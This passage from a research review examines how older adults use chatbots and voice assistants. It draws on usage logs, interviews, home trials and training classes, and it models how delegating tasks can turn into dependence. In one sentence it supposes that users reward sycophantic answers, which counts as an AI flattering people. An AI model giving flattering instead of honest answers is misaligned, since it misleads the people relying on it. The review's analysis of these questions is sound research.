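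Health and medicine was the most common subject, ahead of work and making images. It was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, and 49% of the panel had at least one conversation with it as the main or a secondary subject. The latter figure is close to the share of chatbot users who told Pew they had sought medical advice. Users asked a question in four in five health conversations, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

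A second Rutgers report classified 22% of conversations as health-related. It used a different classifier, which checked every conversation for any health content and counted emotional support as health. Emotional support made up a fifth of the health-related conversations, and questions about a symptom or condition made up a quarter.

OpenAI's own figure is much lower. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* reports that just over 5% of messages worldwide concern healthcare. The definitions probably differ, and so do the countries covered, but counting messages instead of conversations may matter as much. A two-line question about a rash and a three-hour session on a spreadsheet are one conversation each, but the spreadsheet session could contain fifty messages. Conversations are probably the better unit for measuring how many small decisions people bring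 to an assistant.

Becker's Hospital Review also reports OpenAI's finding that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. This is weak evidence that people ask ChatGPT because the clinic is closed. A clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for nearly two-thirds of the hours when most people are awake, so the figure would be almost as high if people asked whenever a question occurred to them. The Rutgers records give a better hint, because health's share of conversations is largest at around five and six in the morning, when it reaches about one in eight.

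In the Rutgers data, older people's letters from the tax office or the pension service fall under politics, government and law. About 7.8% of conversations were in this category, and 53% of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. These personal matters made up about one in 24 of all conversations, more than public affairs did. Rutgers also found that mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did, another sign that people often ask on someone else's behalf.

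The panel has its own bias, because people willing to give a university a year of their conversations are probably more comfortable with technology and less worried about privacy than the average user. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT about a bereavement, for example, may well decline to take part.

### Company and attachment

Companionship makes up a small share of the recorded conversations. In the 2025 study, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. An earlier ranking put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues point out that this ranking drew on Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people are more likely to post about an AI that comforted them than about one that converted a measurement.

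The Rutgers figures imply that about 4% of conversations involve emotional support, roughly double OpenAI's share for relationships and reflection. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that is over a million people. The estimate covers all ages, and older users may make up a small part of it, since they report in surveys that they seek emotional support less often than young users do. None of these figures cover AI companions such as Replika.

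### Checking the answer and acting on it

Users in the Rutgers panel almost never asked ChatGPT to back up what it told them about politics. Only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to an answer. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of them and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. When they disputed an answer, they asserted a view they already held 80% of the time.

These answers are about politics, and people might treat advice on meals or medicines differently. Believing a wrong fact about the Senate does a voter no harm that day, while a woman with diabetes who gets bad advice on portions may see the effect on her glucose meter within hours. However, if the working paper defined politics as the Rutgers report on the subject did, its sample includes many questions about people's own taxes and benefits, where a mistake can be expensive and take months to show up.

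Records also miss any checking that happens outside the chat. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 58.5% of people said they check AI answers to make sure for themselves that the information is accurate, and 52.2% said they check before passing it on to others. Some compare answers from several chatbots, which would leave no sign of their doubt in a ChatGPT record. The true rate of checking is therefore probably well above 0.22%, but the survey also found that people check inconsistently, so it is probably well below what careful users may think.

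OpenAI's measure of quality can't fill this gap. OpenAI uses a model to classify interactions by signs of satisfaction in the user's next message, and by July 2025 good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was highest, above seven, for self-expression. But a user who thanks ChatGPT for a wrong answer counts as satisfied, and users are likely to thank it more for a sycophantic answer than for an honest one.

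A conversation usually doesn't show whether the user cooked the meal, sent the letter or rang the doctor. Experiments are better for measuring how often people follow advice, because researchers can watch the decision. If an AI agent placed an order or made a booking, the log would at least include it.

It is even harder to tell from these records whether the person could have managed alone. A woman who asks for a menu every Sunday for three years leaves about 150 nearly identical requests, and they would look the same whether she still remembered her usual dishes or had forgotten them all.

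## Interviews, diaries and devices placed in homes

An interviewer can ask a woman why she asks ChatGPT for a menu every Sunday, which its records can't show. In May 2026, AARP had 19 people aged 50 and over keep a three-day online diary of how they used AI and what they thought of it, then interviewed 12 of them at length. Mark, with his Buddy, and Charles, with his heat pump, were among them, and AARP's *AI and Independence Among Older Adults* (2026) quotes their reasons.

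These studies have few participants, all of them volunteers. Wolfe, Oh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people aged 65 to 84 for *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults and Their Preferences*. Participants signed up on the website of an American university's research pool and received $50 each for a 45-minute visit to the campus, which ruled out anyone who couldn't use the website or make the journey. The studies also rely on people's accounts of their own motives, and a man who says he uses a chatbot to save time may not mention that he is lonely. Still, logs and surveys get no closer to his reasons, and people often give interviewers reasons that no questionnaire would list.

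### What people hand over and what they keep

AARP sorted the ways its participants used AI to stay independent into seven kinds.

| Use | What one participant did |
|---|---|
| Information | Ron has AI explain things in small steps, at his own level |
| Health | Albert looks for natural remedies, because he dislikes taking so many prescriptions |
| Money | Carrie asked for a script for bargaining with her internet provider |
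| Organisation | Carolyn uses AI to keep track of her to-do list, because she used to forget one or two items in ten |
| Safety | Denny asks Gemini first when something looks suspicious |
| Company | Julie talks to Ash, a companion app, when she can't sleep |
| Inspiration | Albert plans road trips by answering questions about dates and budget |

Carrie called the provider, followed the script and got her bill down from $90 to $30 a month for three years. She will save $2,160 if she would otherwise have kept paying the old price. She was a longtime customer, so the company might have given her a discount without the script. Like Carrie, Charles used AI to prepare and then dealt with the company himself. He printed the AI's questions about his heat pump and handed them to the technician.

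Vicki, who is in AARP's Supported group, would like to hand over more work to AI. Her tax return takes her weeks, and she is trying AI to sort her figures into the same columns as in an earlier return. She expects the job to take minutes. She will probably save less time than she hopes, because she would still need to check the columns for misplaced figures, which are easy to miss.

Vicki is glad to be rid of a chore she hates, but other people want to keep the ones they enjoy. Christine, one of the people Wolfe and colleagues interviewed, would love a machine to make her dinner, but only from her own recipes, because she likes her own cooking. Curt Swarm, a columnist in his late 70s from rural Iowa, is delighted that AI can simplify unreadable medical reports, but he explains in Times Republican's *AI for tech challenged seniors* (2026) that he won't let it write his column, because he writes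 it for pleasure. Whether people lose anything when a chatbot plans their weekly menu may therefore depend on whether they liked deciding what to cook.

Wolfe and colleagues also gave their 28 participants a list of 17 ways an assistant might help care for them and asked which ones interested them. Appointment reminders were the most popular, with 25 people interested. Emergency help interested 22, and health monitoring and medication reminders each interested 21. Only 11 were interested in help with their daily routine and 9 in help with their diet.

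That ranking may change as older people learn what AI assistants can do. Only two of the 28 people interviewed had used ChatGPT, and most of the others who had tried an assistant knew Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant. Clarence, who was hesitant about AI, said he hadn't realised that it could suggest meals. Chatbot use among older Americans has grown quickly since those interviews.

Some participants wanted the technology for somebody else. One of them, Dennis, had looked into a small device with a camera to check on his mother and talk to her while he ran errands. Many people over 65 are carers themselves, so surveys of older people's own needs can easily miss this kind of demand.

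### The fear of being helped too much

Gwen, whom Wolfe and colleagues interviewed for the other study, shared Albert's fear that AI would help too much. She thinks of memory as a muscle that weakens without use, so she is wary of tools that would remember things for her. Yet she already has her phone remind her to take her vitamins. Several other participants feared the same decline, and some thought that relying on technology was lazy and reflected badly on a person's character. Evidence that an assistant doesn't harm memory might not ease these worries if they are partly moral.

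People in both studies feared that using an assistant might make them lose skills. Neither AARP nor Wolfe and colleagues quote anyone who says this has already happened, although people may not notice a gradual loss.

AARP's participants also asked for more automation. They wanted AI that would detect a fall or a stroke and call for help without being asked, and robots that would clean or help them out of a chair. These wishes don't necessarily conflict with Albert's fear of handing over choices he can make himself, such as his meals and clothes, because a fall alarm takes over when a person can't act. AARP adds that users want to decide in advance whom the system contacts and what it shares.

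The three AARP groups set different limits on what they would let AI do. In the youngest group, Mark might let AI invest for him, but only small sums at first. In the middle group, Jeff would let AI track trends in his health but not help with a diagnosis. A company currently reviews his blood pressure and glucose readings and phones him twice a month. He thinks AI could easily do the reviewing, but he would lose the rapport he has with the caller.

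Charles, in the oldest group, won't use AI for health because he can't risk it being wrong about himself or his wife, and he doesn't want a computer running his home. But he took AI's advice on a heat pump, and Denny, in the same group, asks Gemini about possible fraud. The oldest participants seem to object to particular uses, mostly where a mistake would be serious or where they would lose control of the house. Albert, in the youngest group, uses AI to look for alternatives to his prescriptions, which could be much riskier than anything Charles does with it.

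AARP names only two participants in the oldest group, and it lists one participant, Julie, in the youngest group on some pages and in the middle group on another.

Wolfe and colleagues sorted people by attitude instead of age. Adapters welcome new technology, wary people are unsure about it but open to learning, and resisters avoid it. Christine, an adapter, has a robot vacuum cleaner and is almost embarrassed by how easy her life is compared with her parents'. Clarence is wary because he has seen websites show people more and more of whatever they once clicked on. Donna, a resister, thinks technology takes away personal contact and says she ignores it when she can. But she constantly uses her phone to organise things for her church group, including arrangements for a dying friend.

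Donna's dislike of technology is therefore a poor guide to how much of it she uses. The categories also overlap, since the paper uses Raymond as an example of both wariness and resistance, and it doesn't report how many people are in each. They are more useful for understanding why people refuse technology. Patricia, for example, uses only what she has to, and said she would embrace new technology if she were still working and needed it. If she told Pew that she wasn't interested in chatbots, her answer would be true, but it would also mean that nobody had yet shown her one worth learning to use.

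### Eight weeks with an Echo Dot

When interviews ask people what they might want, most participants are guessing. Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, put an assistant in people's homes and asked them about it eight weeks later. The 13 participants, recruited at senior centres in the American Midwest, had an average age of 76 and all lived alone. None had used a voice assistant at home before or taken a computer course in the past two years, so they were closer to the "less technical" user than most of AARP's diary-keepers.

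The researchers installed an Amazon Echo Dot, a small speaker that runs Alexa, and a smart light bulb in each home. They taught participants basic commands, left a list of examples and checked in every week. Participants mostly used the speaker for alarms, reminders, weather, music, timers and shopping lists. After eight weeks, 11 of the 13 had made it part of their daily routine, and one said she would not go without it now. This is reliance but not dependence, because eight weeks is too short for people to lose the skills they used before. One participant said that the shopping list was simple but that it was still hard to break the habit of writing it on paper. A paper list is also cognitive offloading, so for that task the Echo Dot mostly replaced one memory aid with another.

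Participants gave up on tasks that took several attempts. Eight of the 13 were frustrated that they had to word commands so exactly. One woman learned that "cancel the alarm" deleted her repeating alarm, while "turn off the alarm" only stopped it ringing. She used an alarm for her medication, so the wrong command could have made her miss a dose. Another participant's reminders went off without saying what they were for. Another asked for the news without the financial stories but got them anyway. One woman wished she had used her stove timer, because she didn't know she could ask the speaker how many minutes were left.

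Tang and colleagues warn that the Echo Dot is not the most advanced kind of assistant. A chatbot handles loose wording much better and would probably avoid most of these failures, but its mistakes can be harder to catch than a smart speaker's. When the woman with the medication alarm asked how to spell "puree" and the speaker spelled "parade", she knew at once that it had misheard her.

The researchers also asked three questions about loneliness before and after the eight weeks. Total scores could range from 3 to 9, with higher scores meaning less loneliness, and the average rose from 6.62 to 7.92. That is a large change on a short scale, but 12 of the 13 participants said their sense of social connection had not changed, and Tang and colleagues do not claim a measurable effect. The study had no comparison group. At least two researchers also visited each home twice, and someone checked in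 every week. For people living alone, this contact might have improved their mood as much as the speaker did.

Participants valued having a voice in the room. One liked coming in and hearing a "good morning", and called such moments "signs of life". Another enjoyed the speaker's greeting but found that it had stopped listening by the time they replied. Several of the happiest moments involved other people. One woman and her daughter had the speaker play the hokey pokey, and another participant had an impromptu dance party with a son and grandson.

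Other people have found more company in an assistant. Julie, who called Ash a lifesaver, told AARP that it is there for her at one, two or three in the morning and is never tired. Deborah, in the study by Wolfe and colleagues, sometimes thinks of Alexa as her best friend. Ash can keep up a conversation, which explains part of the difference, but Deborah was talking about Alexa, which most of Tang's participants saw only as a tool. Tang and colleagues recruited their participants at senior centres, so all of them had somewhere to go for company. People who rarely leave the house might have become more attached to the speaker, or more disappointed by it.

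### Learning from family

Most of Tang's participants needed help getting started. One said it would have been very frustrating to set up the speaker by themselves. Five said their children or grandchildren had introduced them to voice assistants, and six picked up new uses by watching relatives. Family help can also unintentionally take control away from the user. One participant learned only by chance that the family had set up calls to a daughter to go through Alexa.

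In China, Ji and Liu (2026), in *Who adapts to whom*, interviewed 36 people aged 60 to 79 who had at least tried AI tools, and heard much more about family help that failed. One person wanted to learn but said their children never had the patience to explain things clearly. Another had a phone full of AI apps that a son had installed and nobody used. Several had stopped asking for help because they were afraid of becoming a burden. A chatbot can repeat an explanation as often as needed, so it might suit these people well, but they first need a patient person to show them how to use it.

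Their accounts show most clearly what a first attempt is like for someone with little technical skill. The buttons are tiny, and one careless swipe makes the whole screen jump. The app uses words like "prompt" and "model" without explaining them. Making a picture requires going through five layers of menus, and users forget the steps within days. A voice assistant misses half of what a person says in accented Mandarin. Some participants deleted the apps and went back to Baidu, the Chinese search engine.

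Some also described a racing heart and shaking hands, but Ji and Liu's interview guide included a question about physical reactions "such as a faster heartbeat or sweating", which may have prompted these answers. Ji and Liu conclude that prejudice against older people is the root cause of this anxiety, ahead of poor eyesight or confusing design. They reached this ranking by asking eight academics to judge which of nine causes influenced which others, with comments from the participants. The ranking is informed opinion, but the interviews give it some support, since many participants had heard that old people can't learn new technology.

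A single success can change how people feel about AI. AARP's interviewers guided participants who rated their own skills as low through a task with AI. Afterwards, one participant, James, said he had got over his fear of the first step and wanted to "dive in some more". An interviewer was there to help him, though, and AARP didn't report whether he was still using AI a month later. Confidence seemed to take longer to develop among Tang's participants. One woman said she had only really got into using the speaker in the last few weeks of the study.

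### Classes and whether they work

A class can take the place of a patient relative. Swarm, who had tried ChatGPT a little, answered a newspaper advertisement for a free three-hour course for people over 60, which the county extension office ran over two sessions through Iowa State University. The course taught people to copy a medical report, paste it into an assistant and ask for a simpler version. This is a good first lesson because the benefit is immediate. By contrast, a class that one of Ji and Liu's participants took at a college for older people began with neural networks.

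The best-known American programme is Senior Planet, run by Older Adults Technology Services (OATS), part of AARP. According to OATS's *Empowering Older Adults through Accessible Technology*, OpenAI and Microsoft's Societal Resilience Fund gave OATS $450,000 in 2024. The money paid for ten classes on topics such as everyday uses of AI, chatting with ChatGPT and recognising AI-made images and voices. OATS teaches several of them in Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese as well as English. OpenAI Academy's *AI Skills Jam for Older Adults* describes newer workshops OpenAI runs with Senior Planet, where mentors help people as they practise. People can register by phone, which helps anyone who would get stuck on the online form.

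OATS tested participants' knowledge, attitudes and use of AI at the beginning and end of the grant project, but its account includes no scores. The funders also sell the assistants that the classes teach people to use. The curriculum covers deception and scams, but a company that wants more users has less reason to find out whether some students trust its product too much.

Ko, Nanayakkara and Huff (2025), in *We need to avail ourselves of [GenAI] to enhance knowledge distribution*, built Litti, a chatbot that teaches people about AI, and tested it in one-hour sessions with 12 residents of an assisted living centre in the American Southwest, whose average age was 81. Litti had them search for health information, write a birthday card, confide in it as they might in a companion, and learn about voice cloning and other risks. The average score on an AI literacy questionnaire rose by 0.55 points,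 but the change was not statistically significant. Scores for recognising AI-made content, the skill that would help most against fraud, rose least, by 0.37 points.

The participant with the lowest starting score, 1.64, gained the most, at 2.18 points, and one of the highest scorers fell slightly. This is encouraging for beginners, but people who score unusually low on one test tend to score closer to average on the next anyway. Nine of the 12 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, and one of them regularly used three different chatbots.

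The residents raised a problem that the scores can't measure. A scammer had already called one of them using a voice that sounded like his granddaughter's. Another worried that lessons like this make people comfortable enough with AI to think they know what they are doing and become less careful. Ko and colleagues found no significant increase in trust after the session. They treat low trust as an obstacle, but some distrust is useful to people whom scammers are already calling.

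*Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026) describes a somewhat stronger check on learning. Researchers ran a 90-minute workshop for 35 residents of a community, gave them questionnaires, and watched whether they could complete tasks with a chatbot designed for them. Observation is better evidence than self-rating because people often misjudge their own skill. But a test on the day can't show what participants remember a month later.

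The best evidence that teaching older people has lasting effects comes from training in general technology. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, a review, describes a randomised trial with 97 people aged 65 and over in rural parts of the United States. One group received three months of individual, intergenerational training at home. At six months, both groups reported similar technology use, but the trained group's use then grew faster, and its members were more comfortable with technology. The training was much longer and more personal than a 90-minute workshop, and a study that stopped at six months would have missed most of the benefit.

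The trial counted greater use as a success, which makes sense for email or video calls. A good class on chatbots, though, might lead some people to use them more and others to check the answers more often or stop asking about their medicines. Measuring those effects would require a trial that follows what people do with the advice. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* lists training older people to use generative AI as a subject for future research.

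## Theories of why people delegate and how reliance becomes dependence

Vicki wants to hand over her tax return because she hates doing it, while Christine wants to keep her own recipes because she likes them. Both are weighing the burden of a task against what they get out of it. A short formula can express that choice and show how a sensible habit of delegating could leave someone worse off than if she had never started.

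### What delegating costs and saves

Suppose a person can do a task herself or ask an assistant. Let V be the worth of a good result to her, pS her chance of getting one alone, and pA her chance with the assistant. The other terms are efforts: "self" is the effort of doing the task alone, "ask" the effort of making the request, and "check" the effort of making sure the answer is right. She gains by delegating when

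pA × V − ask − check > pS × V − self

Suppose we measure both worth and effort in points, where one point is the bother of one minute's work. The woman with diabetes might value a good week of dinners at 200 points. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real person.

| How she plans the week | Chance of a good plan | Expected worth | Effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
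| Alone | 0.9 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Assistant, checked | 0.8 | 160 | 30 (ask 10, check 20) | 130 |
| Assistant, unchecked | 0.7 | 140 | 10 (ask 10) | 130 |

Delegating leaves her 40 points better off because it saves her 60 points of effort and lowers the quality of her menus by only 20. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a general version of this result. Even someone who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are may rationally follow the AI when she would perform better alone, because thinking takes effort. Heavy delegation is therefore not, by itself, a sign of laziness or misplaced trust.

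Checking is a closer call because it raises her chance of a good plan from 0.7 to 0.8, a gain worth 20 points, but takes 20 points' worth of effort. If poor eyesight or a limited understanding of carbohydrates raised the effort to 30 points, she would do better to skip it. So the people who find checking hardest have the most reason not to check, and they may also be the least likely to notice a mistake later. Checking is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If the question were whether to stop taking a medicine, and the right answer were worth 2,000 points, the same improvement would be worth 200 points and she should check even if it took her an hour.

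Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this reasoning in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier and when a correct answer paid more. The researchers argue that people often skip checking when it takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. This may apply to diabetic menus, because checking seven dinners properly means adding up the carbohydrate in each, which is a large part of planning them.

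### People who check badly

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller model of the choice to delegate, for people using AI at work. In the model, a worker who delegates decides how much effort to put into checking the result, and redoes the task if she finds a mistake. More effort catches more mistakes, but with diminishing returns.

By their formula, the check in the table is weak. To raise the chance of a good plan from 0.7 to 0.8, the woman has to catch only about 37% of the bad menus and replan those weeks herself. On average, replanning accounts for 10 of her 20 points for checking, and reading the menus accounts for the other 10.

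Huang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a worker's best choice is always to do the whole task herself, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. A tiny change in her skill can therefore move her from doing everything to delegating everything, which a relative might see as sudden carelessness. This jump is partly a product of the model. When the researchers add a penalty that grows faster as people delegate more, partial delegation becomes worthwhile and the change is smoother.

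A better assistant can also lead to worse results. If it improves enough that people who check badly switch to it, but still makes more mistakes than they did, the quality of their work will fall. Huang and colleagues illustrated how to fit the model to data using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician was right on 45% of cases alone and 39% with the AI's help, but took about a third less time with help. One clinician's results can't establish the pattern, but they are an example of the trade between accuracy and speed that the model describes.

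The worker in this model is never worse off for having the AI, because she can always ignore it, but her employer loses from the extra mistakes. A woman planning her own dinners has no employer, but a poor choice may still burden someone else, such as the daughter who drives her to the clinic. It may also harm the woman herself in ten years, if she gives little thought to that now.

### Beliefs, effort and the first step

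People act on their beliefs about pS and pA. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload Indiscriminately* notes that adults often offload according to their beliefs about their own competence, even when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose the woman thinks that unchecked menus are good 78% of the time instead of 70%. Checking then seems worth only 4 points, so she skips it. An older man who has heard all his life that old people can't do sums might underestimate pS and delegate a household budget he could have managed well himself.

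People also offload more when a tool is quick and needs fewer steps, according to *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*. For the participants in China who had to go through five layers of menus to make a picture, asking could easily have taken more effort than it saved. Speaking to an assistant that a grandson has already set up may take almost no effort.

Technology acceptance theories help explain why someone starts using an assistant. In the technology acceptance model, people take up a technology if they expect it to be useful and easy to use. A later version, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, adds practical support and the influence of other people. According to Ji and Liu's summary, anxiety discourages use partly by making a technology seem harder than it is. These theories leave out whether users check the assistant's answers and what happens to their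 own abilities, so they are little help in predicting whether users could stop.

### What psychology adds about later life

Research on cognitive offloading explains why an older person might delegate more. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term broadly enough to include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Gilbert's later computer model, in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024), treats offloading as a trade-off between effort and memory space. Holding one thing in mind crowds out another, while a written reminder takes a little effort but no space in memory. The simulations reproduce many experimental findings, including that people with poorer memory offload more. If memory declines with age, older people should have more reason to use reminders, and probably assistants.

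People seem to delegate out of habit as well as calculation. *Get the unbalance right* reviews evidence that people tend to offload more than they need to, and that they offload more if they have had the chance to before. That earlier chance shouldn't matter if people only weighed the effort and benefits of each choice. The second finding suggests that some users will keep asking for menus just because they asked last week.

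Older people also want fewer options. In *Older Adults Prefer Less Choice Than Young Adults*, Reed, Mikels and Simon (2008) asked 99 students and 102 people aged 60 to 94 at two New York senior centres how many options they would like when choosing a drug plan, doctor, hospital, car, apartment or jam. The older group wanted 4.8 on average and the students 9.8. The gap was widest for cars (6 against 19) and narrowest for drug plans (4 against 6). Within the older group, the number of options people wanted fell with age (r = −0.45).

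Reed and colleagues suggest that older people may want less choice to protect their mood, since more options bring more chances of regret, or because they recognise that they have become worse at comparing complicated information. Young people might also assume that more choice means better or cheaper goods. The study compared different people at one time, so some of the gap could be due to generation rather than age. It also asked people what they wanted and did not measure what they did. *Older Adults Place Lower Value on Choice Relative to Young Adults* (Mikels, Reed and Simon, 2009) came closer to measuring behaviour by asking what people would pay for more drug plans to choose from. Older people again valued extra choice less.

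People who want fewer options aren't necessarily worse at choosing. In *Aging and choice*, Tanius, Wood and colleagues asked 96 adults under 65 and 96 older adults to choose a drug plan from a list of either 6 or 24. People with 24 plans were less likely to choose the best one, but age did not lower performance. *Influences of Complexity on Decision Making in Young and Older Adults* also describes inconsistent age differences in studies that vary how much information people get. Long lists make choosing harder for everyone, and older people may just be more willing to say so.

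In 2007, American pensioners had an average of 55 plans to choose from under Medicare Part D, the government's prescription drug scheme. An assistant that cut those to five would give them about the number they say they want. But an AI agent that enrolled them in a plan would remove a choice they probably wanted to make, and even an assistant that only picked the five would have a lot of influence over which plan they chose.

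Baltes and Baltes (1990), in *Successful aging*, make selection central to a broader theory of ageing. They argue that as people's reserves shrink, they do well by choosing fewer things to pursue, practising those more, and compensating for what they have lost. The pianist Arthur Rubinstein said that in old age he played fewer pieces, practised them more often, and slowed down before fast passages so that they sounded faster. Hearing aids and external memory aids are forms of compensation, and so is asking an assistant to simplify a medical report, as the Iowa columnist does while still writing his own column.

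Baltes and Baltes even accept dependency in one part of life as a way to save strength for another. This helps only if the person chooses it. A man who delegates his bills to have more time for his garden is selecting. If he later finds that he has also stopped deciding what to plant, he has probably drifted into dependence without choosing it. The theory is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any mix of things kept and dropped can look like selection afterwards.

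*Taking time seriously* (Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles, 1999) sets out socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that what people want from others depends on how much time they think they have left. People give priority to learning when they see their time as open-ended and to emotional goals when they see it as limited. Age matters mainly because older people usually have less time left. Younger people's social goals also change when their time is short.

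Socioemotional selectivity theory doesn't clearly predict how older people will use assistants, because it doesn't specify whether talking to software can be emotionally meaningful. An older woman might delegate paperwork to have more time with her sister. She might find a chatbot's company too unsatisfying to bother with, or she might value a chatbot that always answers kindly. Some findings also challenge the theory itself. In *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge that several studies did not link a sense of limited time to better wellbeing, and some linked it to worse wellbeing.

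### Four routes from reliance to dependence

An assistant can't make a sensible user worse off if she can always ignore it and using it changes nothing else. Dependence begins when the second condition fails. Suppose that after three years of Sunday requests, the woman's chance of planning a good week alone has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, and the effort of doing so has risen from 90 points to 120. Planning alone is now worth 20 points to her (an expected benefit of 140 minus 120 for effort).

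Before, she would have stopped using an unchecked assistant once it succeeded less than 50% of the time, because at that rate it was worth the same 90 points as planning alone. Now that planning alone is worth only 20 points, she would keep using it until its success rate fell below 15%. She would put up with bad menus about six weeks in seven, because the assistant would still be the better of her two options each Sunday. If the service closed, she would drop to 20 points, 70 below where she started. Had she kept her old skill, she would have gone back to 90, and her habit would have been reliance rather than dependence.

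The most familiar way reliance becomes dependence is through loss of skill. In the example, the fall in her chance of success would by itself lower the point at which she leaves from 50% to 30%. A person who can no longer estimate the carbohydrate in a meal will also find it harder to check the assistant's menus, which makes delegating without checking more attractive.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how reliance becomes dependence as a loop in which practice builds skill, delegation erodes it, and people delegate more when doing so has recently worked better. The model has two stable outcomes, high skill with little delegation and low skill with a lot of delegation, and two people who begin almost alike can end up in different ones. This split occurs because people adjust how much they delegate to what works. If they always delegated the same share of tasks,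 there would be only one stable outcome.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about recovering lost skills. Its model assumes that people learn in proportion to the skill they already have, so someone whose skill has fallen almost to zero can barely rebuild it even after the AI is gone. This result depends heavily on that assumption, and the model leaves out teachers. Widowers who have never cooked do learn to cook, usually because somebody teaches them. The model fits better for someone trying to recover a skill alone, as an isolated user may have to when their assistant shuts down.

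A person's sense of how much effort is normal can change while her skill stays the same. Someone who used to spend ninety minutes planning menus every Sunday may find that absurd after three years of getting them in seconds. If the planning came to feel like 120 minutes of work and nothing else changed, she would stay with the assistant until it fell below 35%. Confidence may change too. Tran and colleagues hypothesize that people who habitually hand their judgement to a fluent assistant may come to see their own unaided thinking as inadequate. Changed expectations should be easier to reverse than lost skill, since a few weeks of planning alone might make it feel normal again, but someone who thinks she can't do it may never try.

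She can also lose the people she used to ask. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, point out that people have offloaded their thinking onto one another for countless generations, so the table could include a row for asking her daughter. Suppose the daughter's menus would be good 95% of the time, worth 190 points, but the woman hates being a burden, which takes off 70 points. The net is 120, slightly below the assistant's score. If asking took off only 50, the daughter would score higher. Fear of burdening their children, which several of Ji and Liu's participants described, may push people towards an assistant even when their family would give better help. After a year without such requests, the daughter may know less about her mother's diet, and asking her may feel more awkward.

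Practical help often brings company. In the nursing-home research that Baltes and Baltes describe, staff responded promptly when residents needed care and mostly ignored them when they managed alone. Residents who acted dependent got attention as well as help, but risked losing the ability to look after themselves. Human help can therefore create dependence too, though that dependence may be worth accepting for someone who would otherwise see nobody. If an AI assistant takes over the practical help, the people who used to provide it may no longer have a reason to visit.

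*Designing with Tensions* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 who used chatbots for emotional support, and found that they often did so when other support felt inaccessible. Twelve of them lived with family, so living with others did not guarantee having someone to confide in. For these users, the chatbot may have filled a gap in support that it didn't create. Losing it could still hurt them badly, and some were distressed when a chatbot's safety features interrupted a conversation.

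The assistant can become hard to leave. After three years it may have stored her blood-sugar targets, the foods she dislikes and the week her grandson comes to stay. Suppose this information raises the success rate of its unchecked menus from 70% to 80%, for a net of 150 points. A rival without it would offer 130 at first, and she would have to spend an evening entering her details. She might then accept a higher price or a worse service from the first assistant. This lock-in isn't dependence in the full sense if she can still plan as well as she once did, but it becomes dependence if the assistant has replaced the notebook where she wrote everything down, because she would lose her records if the service ended.

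### The case for offloading

People have feared losing their abilities to tools at least since Socrates, who worried that writing would make people forgetful. Writing probably did weaken the habit of memorising long texts, but few people would give up writing to get it back. Defenders of offloading can make the same argument about assistants. If an assistant saves an older woman with limited energy an hour of working through menus, she can use that hour for something she cares about more.

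There is good evidence that reminders help memory, and *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that they can cut errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that people who offload perform better at the task but remember less of what they offloaded. Gilbert's model reproduces this loss, and also reproduces a gain, in which people remember other things better once they have written something down. That gain shrinks when the reminders are unreliable. A chatbot that sometimes invents an appointment would therefore free up less memory than a paper diary, because its user would also have to remember the real date.

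Even dependence might be worthwhile. In the example, the woman gains 40 points a week, or 6,240 over three years. If the assistant then vanished and left her 70 points a week worse off than before she started, it would take about 89 weeks to cancel those gains. Within that time she might well relearn how to plan or find another assistant. Dependence looks much worse if the skill is managing insulin, where one bad week can put her in hospital, or if she has lost a friend.

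The two sides could therefore agree on every mechanism and still disagree about the size of the effects. To settle this, they would need to know how quickly a particular skill fades, whether people spend the time they save on anything they value, and how likely the assistant is to become unavailable.

### Three predictions

If people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, they will check little. They should check least where checking takes about as much work as the task, and more where a mistake would be serious or the assistant makes its answer easy to verify. Members of the Rutgers panel very rarely asked for evidence, which fits this prediction, but blind trust would have the same effect. A better test is to vary the stakes or the effort of checking. If people still accept answers just as readily, habit or trust is probably the better explanation.

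If delegation erodes skills or changes expectations, people should do worse unaided after a long period of it. Researchers should compare them with their own earlier performance, or with similar people who never delegated, because those who start using an assistant may already have been struggling. Researchers should also allow time for recovery, which helps separate the two explanations. Someone who is slow and irritable the first Sunday she plans her week without the assistant, but back to normal by the fourth, had mostly changed her expectations, while someone who still can't plan a week after several months has probably lost skill. If offloading frees people to do other things, they should do better at those things. Both predictions could be true of the same person, so studies should test those other activities as well as the delegated task.

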